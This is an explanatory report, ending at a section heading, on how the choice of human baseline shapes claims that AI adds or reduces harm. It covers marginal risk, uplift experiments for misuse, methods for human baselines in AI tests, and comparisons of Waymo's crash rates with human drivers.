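# Choosing the human baseline when judging whether AI makes harm worse

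## What does it mean to say that AI makes a harm worse?

A claim that artificial intelligence (AI) makes a harm worse or rarer compares AI with something else. The baseline is the situation, person or system used for that comparison. Two people can accept the same measurements and reach opposite conclusions because they use different baselines. This can happen in road safety, in the moderation of online speech, and in the debate over whether chatbots could help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks.

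Suppose a warehouse stores drums of chemicals, some of which are dangerous when placed side by side. For every 10,000 drums, an AI system sends 300 to the wrong bay, while the average worker missends 500 and the best specialist 100. The AI system therefore prevents 200 mistakes if the baseline is the average worker, but causes 200 if it is the best specialist.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI system, so it often helps to ask who would otherwise have sorted the drums. If the warehouse would have staffed the shift with average workers, AI has made it safer, and the specialist's 1% is only something to aspire to. If the manager replaces the specialist with the software, that 1% is the performance the warehouse gave up. A baseline need not be the counterfactual. A regulator may have good reasons to hold a machine to the standard of a specialist whom nobody would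 have hired, but that comparison measures how good the machine is, not what changed when it was introduced.

### Total risk and added risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of a harm. Absolute risk is the total expected harm, whatever its causes. Marginal risk is the part that depends on the comparison:

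marginal risk = risk with the AI system − risk under the baseline

A positive result means added risk and a negative one means reduced risk. In the warehouse, if the risk is the chance of a misplaced drum, the marginal risk is minus two percentage points against the average worker and plus two against the specialist. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system, uses the same subtraction but treats risk as a list of quantities, including safety, fairness, privacy and cost. A system can then do better on one and worse on another, in which case there is no single answer to whether it is riskier.

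Marginal risk is attractive partly because it is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, as *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out, so there is little evidence for estimating the absolute risk from an AI model. Some older industries do set absolute limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers increasingly work with marginal risk instead. It compares this approach to a European transport principle under which a new system may carry no more risk than the existing state of the art.

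Marginal risk is a difference, so it leaves out how large the total risk is. It can be zero even when the situation is terrible, as long as AI hasn't made it worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to accept an old process because it has not yet caused a major failure or because nothing better exists, and rarely because anyone has measured its risk.

Ratios can mislead in a different way, because they leave out how likely the harm already was. Suppose AI doubles a one-in-a-million chance of one disaster and raises the chance of another, equally bad disaster from 10% to 11%. The doubling sounds worse, but it adds only one chance in a million, while the second increase adds one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times as much. Koessler and colleagues state their sample limit as a difference: the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic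 damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

A rate per attempt can also mislead, because AI may change the number of attempts. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. They do this with and without AI, then add up the differences across the types of attack. Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt a thousand frauds a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes a loss of $50,000. The annual loss is $1 million. If AI makes fraud so easy that criminals make three thousand attempts, but their clumsier attempts succeed only 1% of the time, the annual loss rises to $1.5 million even though each attempt is less dangerous.

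### Replacement and assistance

AI can replace a person or assist one, and we can learn little about one case from evidence about the other. In replacement, AI does the task instead of a person, as in the warehouse example. The main examples of replacement in this report are driverless cars and automated content moderation. In assistance, a person still does the task but uses AI as a tool, and the fair comparison is with a similar person who lacks it. Most of the argument about biological weapons concerns assistance, as does much of the argument about cyberattacks. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with AI than a similar person does with the baseline tools.

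Chen and colleagues work through a case in which AI replaces a human reviewer. Two people independently score each application an organisation receives, and a third steps in when their weighted scores differ by more than a set amount, say one point on a five-point scale. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two reviewers with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Nobody knows which of the old scores were right, so the method compares the new arrangement with the old one on things an evaluator can observe, such as consistency. This is practical, but it can miss shared bias, because two reviewers with the same prejudice can score consistently. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that the existing systems with which evaluators compare AI often never went through formal certification. Finding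 that an AI system is no worse than the one it replaces is therefore only as reassuring as the old system was.

Measuring how much AI assists people requires an experiment with human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, describes the common design, in which one group works with AI tools while a control group has only basic internet access. This restriction is hard to enforce because people in the control group can use a commercial chatbot at home. If they do, the measured gap between the groups shrinks and AI looks less helpful than it is.

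People often confuse how an AI system compares with human experts with how much it adds to what a person can already do. A system that performs worse than every specialist would be a poor replacement for any of them, yet it might transform what a beginner can do. A model may also outscore specialists on a written exam but add nothing to a plot that has stalled because the plotters lack a laboratory. Whether fewer mistakes are good also depends on the task, since they are an improvement in a warehouse but a harm when they help someone plan an attack.

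Some feared harms fit neither pattern. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that first estimates a risk without language models, using historical frequencies and past incidents, and then estimates what the models add. The paper notes that the procedure works differently for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, because those have no baseline without AI.

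### Which people, with which tools, at which date

Every baseline involves three choices, stated or not. The first is whether the people are beginners, ordinary professionals, leading specialists or actual criminals. How researchers recruit and test them can by itself change the result, as the next section discusses. The second is which tools those people have. Almost any AI system looks powerful when compared with a beginner who has no tools, but a beginner with a search engine, textbooks and ordinary software sets a harder test.

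The baseline's date matters because the tools keep changing. Suppose beginners complete some dangerous task in 2% of attempts with the technology of 2021, in 6% with the AI models already on the market, and in 7% with a new model. The new model raises the success rate by five percentage points compared with 2021 technology and by one point compared with existing models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the first a pre-AI baseline and the second a post-AI baseline, and finds that developers are inconsistent about saying which they use. Williams and colleagues list other baselines in use or under discussion, including a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. A later section covers the dispute over whether the baseline should move at all.

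Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, so the word alone does not settle what it means to say that AI makes a harm worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes these differences. The research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI Safety Institute used the term to mean help for bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used it, and when it did, it meant a change from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison. The paper also proposes that a researcher should be able to state any uplift finding in one sentence that names the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the human outcome, the counterfactual and the period of the study. A claim such as "AI gives attackers uplift" leaves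 out nearly all of these details.

### How marginal risk entered AI policy

The term became prominent in a debate over open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training and uses to run) anyone can download. A developer cannot recall such a model or monitor how people use it, and by early 2024 governments in the United States, the European Union and Britain were considering how to respond. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, credits a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others with asking people to compare the risk of open models with that of closed models or older technology. In February 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this suggestion into a six-step procedure.

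Their own example of sexual images that someone fakes without the subject's consent shows how the steps run:

1. Identify the threat. Here it is mostly individuals, or groups organised online, who make pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Photoshop had long served this purpose, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
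3. Describe the existing defences, such as a charity that coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Open models let people with no skill produce images of a specific person, and real cases had followed.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. The models run on a phone, so stopping their spread was not feasible, though platforms could act against versions built for this purpose.
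6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, including the chance that abuse moves to small or encrypted sites.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here. Using the same steps, they found a low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. That second assessment dates from early 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and does not cover the far stronger models released since.

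When they applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. It may describe a danger accurately without showing how much of it is new. For instance, researchers might show that a model gives correct information about pandemic pathogens without checking whether the same information is on the internet.

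As its authors acknowledge, the framework offers no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of release, and it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. The comparison it calls for is also still uncommon. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends comparing each open release with existing tools and proprietary models, and reports that most evaluations still do not do so systematically. It adds that a comparison on release day is not conclusive, since other people can later retrain an open model and remove its safeguards.

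### Measuring the gain on people

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a leading AI model, beyond what conventional tools already enable. They argue that hardly any existing safety tests measure this. Benchmarks put fixed questions to a model with no user present. Human raters judge whether an answer is harmful but do not try to use it. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into dangerous output and stop when they succeed, so they do not learn whether anyone could act on the output or whether a web search would have worked as well.

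They ask for at least three conditions in every experiment: people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. The AI-only condition is easy to overlook. If the AI system alone scores as well as people who use it, those people are only passing on its work, and the system is close to replacing them rather than assisting them.

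Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio as their main measure, U = HAI/H, where HAI is people's performance with AI and H is their performance without it. A value of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means that AI has multiplied performance by five. If people could not do the task without AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

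A ratio allows comparison between studies with different scoring systems, but it brings back the problem of doubling a tiny risk. If beginners go from no chance at all to one in a million, U is infinite. If trained chemists go from 10% to 40%, U is only 4. That is below 5, the value Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about when deciding how many participants to recruit. They recommend that developers publish the underlying scores along with the ratio, which matters a good deal because readers can calculate the difference from the scores but not from U alone.

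Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use harmless stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that results on a stand-in predict results on the tasks of real concern, but they admit it has yet to be gathered. The published record is also thin. Their table of earlier work lists nine evaluations, nearly all by AI companies. Four give no sample size and four have no uplift figure. The reported uplift figures run from 0.94, meaning that people with AI did slightly worse, to 2.5.

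## Which people can AI be compared with, and how is their performance measured?

Measured uplift depends as much on how people perform without AI as on how they perform with it. Suppose 50% of participants with AI complete a task and 20% of those without it do, a ratio of 2.5. If the participants without AI got discouraged and gave up early, and 40% of them would have succeeded had they kept trying, the ratio should have been 1.25. Poor human results also make an AI system that replaces people look better by comparison. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task, under stated conditions, so researchers have to decide whom to recruit and how to test them.

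### Who the people are

Comparing AI with the average person shows where it falls within the range of human ability. This comparison makes most sense for tasks that nearly everyone does. For specialised work it sets a very low standard, since software can read X-rays better than the average person and still be dangerous in a hospital.

An employer thinking of replacing staff would naturally compare AI with the typical worker in the job, but researchers often use a more select group. According to the Transformer newsletter article *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, professionals with at least four years in their field, and 14 on average, designed the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval test. A firm whose staff are mostly in their first or second year would learn little about its own situation from a comparison with such experienced people.

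Another approach is to use a professional's finished work as the baseline. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which judges compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. A second professional of equal skill would probably score below 100%, because judges would sometimes prefer the first one's work. An AI could therefore be as good as the professionals and still score well below 100%.

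The careful professional is a standard for how well people ought to do the work. Researchers can't recruit people who are careful all the time, so they have to write the standard down or simulate it, as engineers do when they model a driver who is always attentive. The research group Epoch AI used its own expectations as an employer. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on tasks such as graphic design and research planning by the standards they apply to human work, and the two best models averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard for an employee. That finding compares AI with what an employer asks for, and doesn't show how often Epoch's employees meet the same standard.

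Comparing AI with experts shows whether it can supply a skill that few people have. This is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends experts as the most informative baseline for many chemical and biological tests. It also warns that "expert" is a vague term that can include people whose knowledge has little to do with the threat. For example, a professor of plant genetics is an expert in biology but may never have grown a virus.

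The best available expert is the right comparison for judging whether AI has gone beyond what people can do. But this comparison doesn't show what AI would change unless that expert would otherwise do the job.

### Intent and skill

The remaining candidate is the threat actor, a person or group that intends harm. Comparing what threat actors can do with and without AI is the most direct way to find out how much harm AI adds. It is easy to confuse this with a comparison with experts, but threat actors are defined by their intent and may have little skill. Someone who wants to poison a town's water may have failed school chemistry, while a toxicologist with thirty years of laboratory experience may have no wish to hurt anyone. A chatbot might give the would-be poisoner new abilities but tell the toxicologist nothing new, so a company that says it tests for "the worst case" needs to explain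 whether it means the most malicious people or the most capable.

Resources matter as well. A group with a laboratory, a year and a million dollars can do much more than an equally skilled and equally hostile group with a kitchen and a weekend.

Researchers cannot recruit volunteers who intend harm, so honest people with similar training stand in for criminals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that test designers also imitate, where they can, the conditions under which likely threat actors would work. The results can still understate what an attacker could do, because a volunteer paid for eight hours lacks a fanatic's patience. They can also overstate it, because the volunteer does not have to hide from the police or buy supplies without attracting attention. A test of skill cannot show how many people intend harm, which matters when estimating the total risk.

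### How the conditions of a test change the human score

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test conditions can change a human baseline. The study used 960 image-question pairs from ten existing tests of AI vision, each with two possible answers. In one condition, participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for the eyes to move, and read the question only afterwards. In another, they read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked. They answered 67% correctly in the first condition and 81% in the second, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 20 AI models in the study, 13 scored higher than people who saw the image briefly, but only 6 scored higher than people who had unlimited time.

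The largest discrepancy concerned V*, a test of small details in large images. Its creators published a human score of 98.95%, while participants in Kang and colleagues' experiment averaged 61% at best. A model that scored 80% would be well below human performance by the first figure and well above it by the second. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and reduced the number of possible answers. They suggest that some details may have been impossible to make out on a screen of fixed size.

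Recruitment can matter just as much. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models, recruited 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. Any of these groups could supply the "human" score for the test. The groups are also small. If 40% of all engineers could do a pass-or-fail task, the result from a random sample of 12 would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, compared with about 10 for a sample of 100. Giving each person many questions removes some of this noise, but not the chance that the 12 people recruited happen to be unusual.

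Two studies collected human baselines under very different rules. *AwarenessBench* gave participants up to about five hours and allowed pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but not search engines or chatbots. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people online at £15 an hour. They answered 18 questions in 53 minutes on average, about three minutes each, and could use the internet and AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. The second baseline measures people with some help from AI, which is a reasonable picture of how people now work but cannot show what they would have achieved without it.

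Pay and effort matter because bored participants do worse than they could. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that this can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because it outscores experts who were hardly trying. When AI would replace people, such as moderators or drivers, the same error makes it look safer than it is, because the people tested performed below their usual level.

### The average attempt or the best one

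Researchers also have to turn many human results into one number, such as the mean, the median or the best score. Suppose five people score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 points. The median, or middle score, is 30, but the one exceptional score of 100 raises the mean to 40. An AI system that scores 35 points therefore beats the median but not the mean.

Taking the best attempt raises the baseline much further. If each expert succeeds with probability *p*, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* experts succeeds is:

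1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each expert independently has a 40% chance of success (*p* = 40%), two experts both fail 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so the better of the two succeeds 64% of the time. With three experts, the best succeeds 78% of the time. An AI system that succeeds in half its attempts therefore beats the average expert but does worse than the better of two, even though all the experts are equally good. The best result also keeps rising as researchers recruit more people, so "the best human score" is hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried.

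The gain shrinks if experts tend to fail on the same tasks. If all of them can do the same 40% of tasks and none can do the rest, the best attempt from any number of them still succeeds only 40% of the time. The calculation also depends on someone being able to tell which attempt worked. Checking computer code may be as easy as running it, but checking a laboratory procedure could take months.

AI systems can also have several attempts. The system that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in two independent attempts 75% of the time, beating the best of two experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends reporting a model's mean and maximum performance in most cases, because the mean describes typical behaviour but a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause serious harm. A fair comparison should state how many attempts each side had and how the researchers chose among them.

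### What researchers should report

Many published human scores come with too little information for a reader to check any of this. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced tests of AI vision and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28% gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues stress that these are gaps in documentation and that the original studies may have been careful.

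Studies in which people judge AI-written text, rather than compete with AI, have similar gaps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of research papers on long texts, found that 15% of the papers omitted the sample size and 23% omitted the number of judges. None had used a power analysis to calculate in advance how many observations were needed to detect a difference of a given size.

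In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines across AI evaluation. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) summarise the review in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, reporting that it found small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to reach, people and models answering different questions, and results with no measure of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues recommend power calculations, recruitment that avoids selection bias, comparable statistics for people and models, and incentives for participants to try. They also note that a test built for a model may need a new interface before people can take it fairly, and that shortening it to save money can make human and model scores less comparable.

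*STREAM (ChemBio)* builds on these recommendations and turns them into requirements for reports on chemical and biological tests, with a minimum level and a level that earns full credit:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications; for experts, the field and their education or experience | How the researchers recruited them |
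| Results | Suitable summary statistics, such as the mean score | The uncertainty, and why these statistics are suitable |
| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | What motivated participants, and how long they typically spent on a question |
| If there is no human baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the model's score | Details that support the reason, and why the alternative is valid |

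The developer's own report must also disclose any likely bias in recruitment and any important difference between the human and AI tests, even if another organisation tested the people. The standard uses an invented example to show why uncertainty matters. In it, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 72%. If a model scored 65%, nobody could confidently say that it was better than experts of this kind.

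A developer may leave out the human baseline if obtaining one would be illegal, unsafe or too expensive, or if weaker models have already surpassed people by so much that human scores would no longer be informative. It can then use thresholds set by a panel of experts or, if its model is not among the most advanced, the score of a more capable model. But if each model only has to compare well with the last, a series of such model comparisons can hide how dangerous the models have become. The standard governs what developers disclose, so a developer can still earn full credit for a poor baseline if its report describes that baseline in full.

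### Leading specialists or educated adults

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and draw conclusions from them. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 specialists with relevant research experience who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two specialists attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

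To help the specialists do good work, Jaffe and Sherburn paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The specialists then had the same limits as the models, 40 hours on one advanced chip and 120 hours in total. The same AI agent wrote and ran everyone's code so that programming skill would not decide the outcome, but the specialists could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An average human attempt cost $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour.

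Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the expert baseline needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For Claude Fable 5.1 the estimate was 1.7 times, but the interval ran from 0.75 to 3.7, so it is unclear whether that model was better than the experts. The choice of measure makes a large difference, because Opus 5.5's advantage was only 1.14 times when measured by the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time.

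The test is demanding for the models because it compares each model's average score over its runs with the best human attempt. However, an automated monitor that rejected experiments with unclear descriptions worked against the human specialists. It rejected more than five experiments per human attempt, compared with about one for every two attempts by Opus 5.5. The specialists' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time, which suggests that they were still learning the system. But rejections used none of their computing time, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not consider them clear evidence that the test understated human ability.

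The human and AI attempts had equal limits on computing time, but they also differed greatly in cost. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so the price of one human attempt would buy about 32 runs. On a simple pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeded 10% of the time would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 independent attempts. A comparison at equal cost may be more informative than one at equal computing time for a laboratory deciding which researcher to employ, or for a criminal with a fixed budget.

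*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a much broader comparison group: a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This sample is meant to capture both the breadth of human ability and the knowledge that people usually gain through schooling and adult life. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The paper divides these into ten, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare AI with the sample on each one. People and AI systems would receive the same instructions and the same access to tools.

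The result would be a percentile for each of the ten abilities. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile would match nearly everyone in it. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to equal the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The same problem applies to *TasteVal*, which uses the best of only a few attempts as the baseline for each task.

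Each design would be a poor substitute for the other. An AI system could outperform most educated adults at everything and still be worse than every specialist *TasteVal* recruited. Another might design better experiments than those specialists but have trouble with something most adults find easy. A sample of the public is also a weak baseline for rare and dangerous skills, because a thousand randomly chosen adults may include nobody who can culture a virus. Even the 99th percentile would then not show how AI compares with people who can.

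### The case against a single "human level"

Romero and colleagues argue that the idea of one human level is misleading. It reduces people with very different abilities to a single value and ignores the extremes. It also confuses how hard the questions are with who answered them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, specialists average about 70%. A model that scores 85% is above human level if "human" means those specialists, but we can infer little from this about how it compares with people in general, or on other kinds of task. Many human samples also come from Western, educated and wealthy populations.

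Their alternative is to describe the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. If that share is *p*, the level of difficulty is:

*L* = −log_B(*p*)

Here *B* is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With *B* = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. An AI system would then have a level for each ability.

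The results partly support their objection. Romero and colleagues started from an existing set of scales that described each level in writing and assumed that *B* was 10 throughout. They estimated *B* at about 32 for the volume of material a person has to handle, about 5 for knowledge, and about 1 for comprehension. One step up the scale therefore made success about 32 times rarer for volume but hardly rarer at all for comprehension. Two systems at "level 3" on different abilities would not be equally exceptional by human standards.

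But nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on these questions, so Romero and colleagues had language models estimate the world population's success rate. They gave each model the question, the success rate in a known group and a description of that group. To check the method, they had models use the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, to predict the results of everyone who took a test. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On an international school test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted success rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse on that test. The check also covers only predictions from part of a sample to the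 whole sample, and predictions for the world's population remain untested.

Even with a better scale, evaluators would still have to choose which people matter for a particular decision. A hospital considering an AI system needs to know how its own radiologists perform, and their rank among eight billion people helps little. A population scale could be more useful for assessing misuse, since it would show how rare a dangerous skill is and how much more common AI might make it. But the questions Romero and colleagues used come mostly from school tests and reasoning puzzles, and a skill that is rare in the population may be more or less common among people who intend harm.

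## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Driverless cars have an unusually long safety record because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads and American regulators require companies to report crashes. In that record, Waymo's cars crash far less often than the average human driver in the same cities. Much less is known about other companies' cars. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), those companies do not publish how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

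### How to build a fair crash rate

The usual measure is crashes per million miles, but the figures for driverless cars and human drivers rarely include the same kinds of crashes and miles.

Reporting rules cause the largest distortion. Until June 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required driverless car companies to report almost any collision, however slight. Human drivers don't report about half of all their crashes, or about a third of those that injure someone, often because they fear higher insurance premiums. Comparing reported crashes therefore makes driverless cars look worse than they are.

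*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) shows how much the comparison depends on which crashes are counted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, employs the researchers and paid for the study. Between 2021 and 2024, driverless Waymo cars covered about 50 million miles and had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate appears 83% higher. The researchers then read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 64 of the 372 met that test, which lowers Waymo's rate to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate.

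This method depends on judgement, often about vague descriptions that the companies wrote. To be cautious, Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful cases as reportable. For injury crashes, Waymo instead raises the human count, assuming that 100 crashes took place for every 68 that police record. This correction uses a national estimate, which may be wrong for a particular city. Researchers can also restrict the comparison to crashes that are hard to hide, such as those in which an airbag inflates, but these are rarer, so chance affects the result more.

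*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as the human baseline and took their crashes from ride-hail records instead of police reports. The lowest rate it gives for any group of human or automated drivers is 14.1 crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put the police-reported rate for human drivers in the San Francisco area at 2.4. Comparing driverless-car crashes from sources like the ride-hail records with human crashes from police reports would show a large difference even if the two drove equally well.

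Another mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two vehicles. A driverless car company counts only its own car in a collision, so its rate should be compared with the rate of human-driven vehicles in crashes. Waymo explains this problem on its safety page and gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first figure would understate the human rate by over 40%.

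The human and driverless miles should also come from similar roads and vehicles. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them only in the human figures would make people look safer. Waymo leaves freeways out, as do Teoh and colleagues. Waymo limits its baseline to passenger vehicles, while Teoh and colleagues also include lorries and motorcycles. The difference is small because passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles.

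Comparisons between Waymo and human drivers still don't match some driving conditions. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage figures for human drivers are yearly averages, so researchers cannot adjust for time of day. About 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of those involving human drivers. This could mean that Waymo drives more at night or that it drives less well then. Waymo's record also includes hardly any driving in snow.

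### Waymo's own figures

In September 2026, Waymo (2026) published crash figures for 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June. The figures count every crash regardless of fault and include injuries to people outside the Waymo car.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
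|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exact. This makes them too narrow for injuries, because the correction for unreported crashes is uncertain. The first row is based on only about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

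An earlier study led by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and used largely the same method. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, with an interval from roughly 40% to 99%. The longer record has narrowed that uncertainty considerably. The largest reduction in the 2025 study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and the newer data show the same pattern. Waymo had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected.

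Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation. When the total was about 170 million miles, Hawkins, a transport journalist, reported that some safety advocates considered the data incomplete. The data on serious injuries are the least certain to be complete, because Waymo classifies these injuries from police reports and marks a crash as unknown if it cannot obtain the report in time.

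### The insurers' study

Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Los Angeles accounts for a large share of the human miles but few of Waymo's, which slightly skews the overall comparison. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the 68% to 67%.

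The results varied more between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above, but that figure is based on just two crashes in about half a million miles.

Even when everyone agrees to use the average driver, the choice of human baseline still matters a lot, as San Francisco shows. The table compares the two sources' injury crash rates for human drivers. The middle column applies Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to Teoh and colleagues' figures.

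| Human injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | With the correction | Waymo's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The sources agree closely on Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's baseline for San Francisco is 3.6 times as high as Teoh and colleagues'. The difference is most likely geographic. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including surrounding places such as Oakland. Waymo used the counties where it operates and gave more weight to the streets where its cars spend the most time, which are often dense and dangerous. Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is 90% below its own baseline and 64% below the corrected figure for the wider area.

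Waymo's baseline is closer to what would have happened without driverless cars, since someone who takes one across the city centre would probably otherwise have gone in a car with a human driver. However, it relies on a model of how risk varies from street to street. The wider area is easier to define and check, but it includes quiet suburbs that Waymo's cars seldom visited. In San Francisco, Waymo does better than human drivers on injuries against both baselines, but by very different margins.

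Teoh and colleagues' counts for particular kinds of crash are small. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, based on two crashes. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later data are much more informative because they cover more than five times the mileage, and they show 86% fewer cyclist crashes with injuries.

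### Comparing crashes when nobody knows the miles

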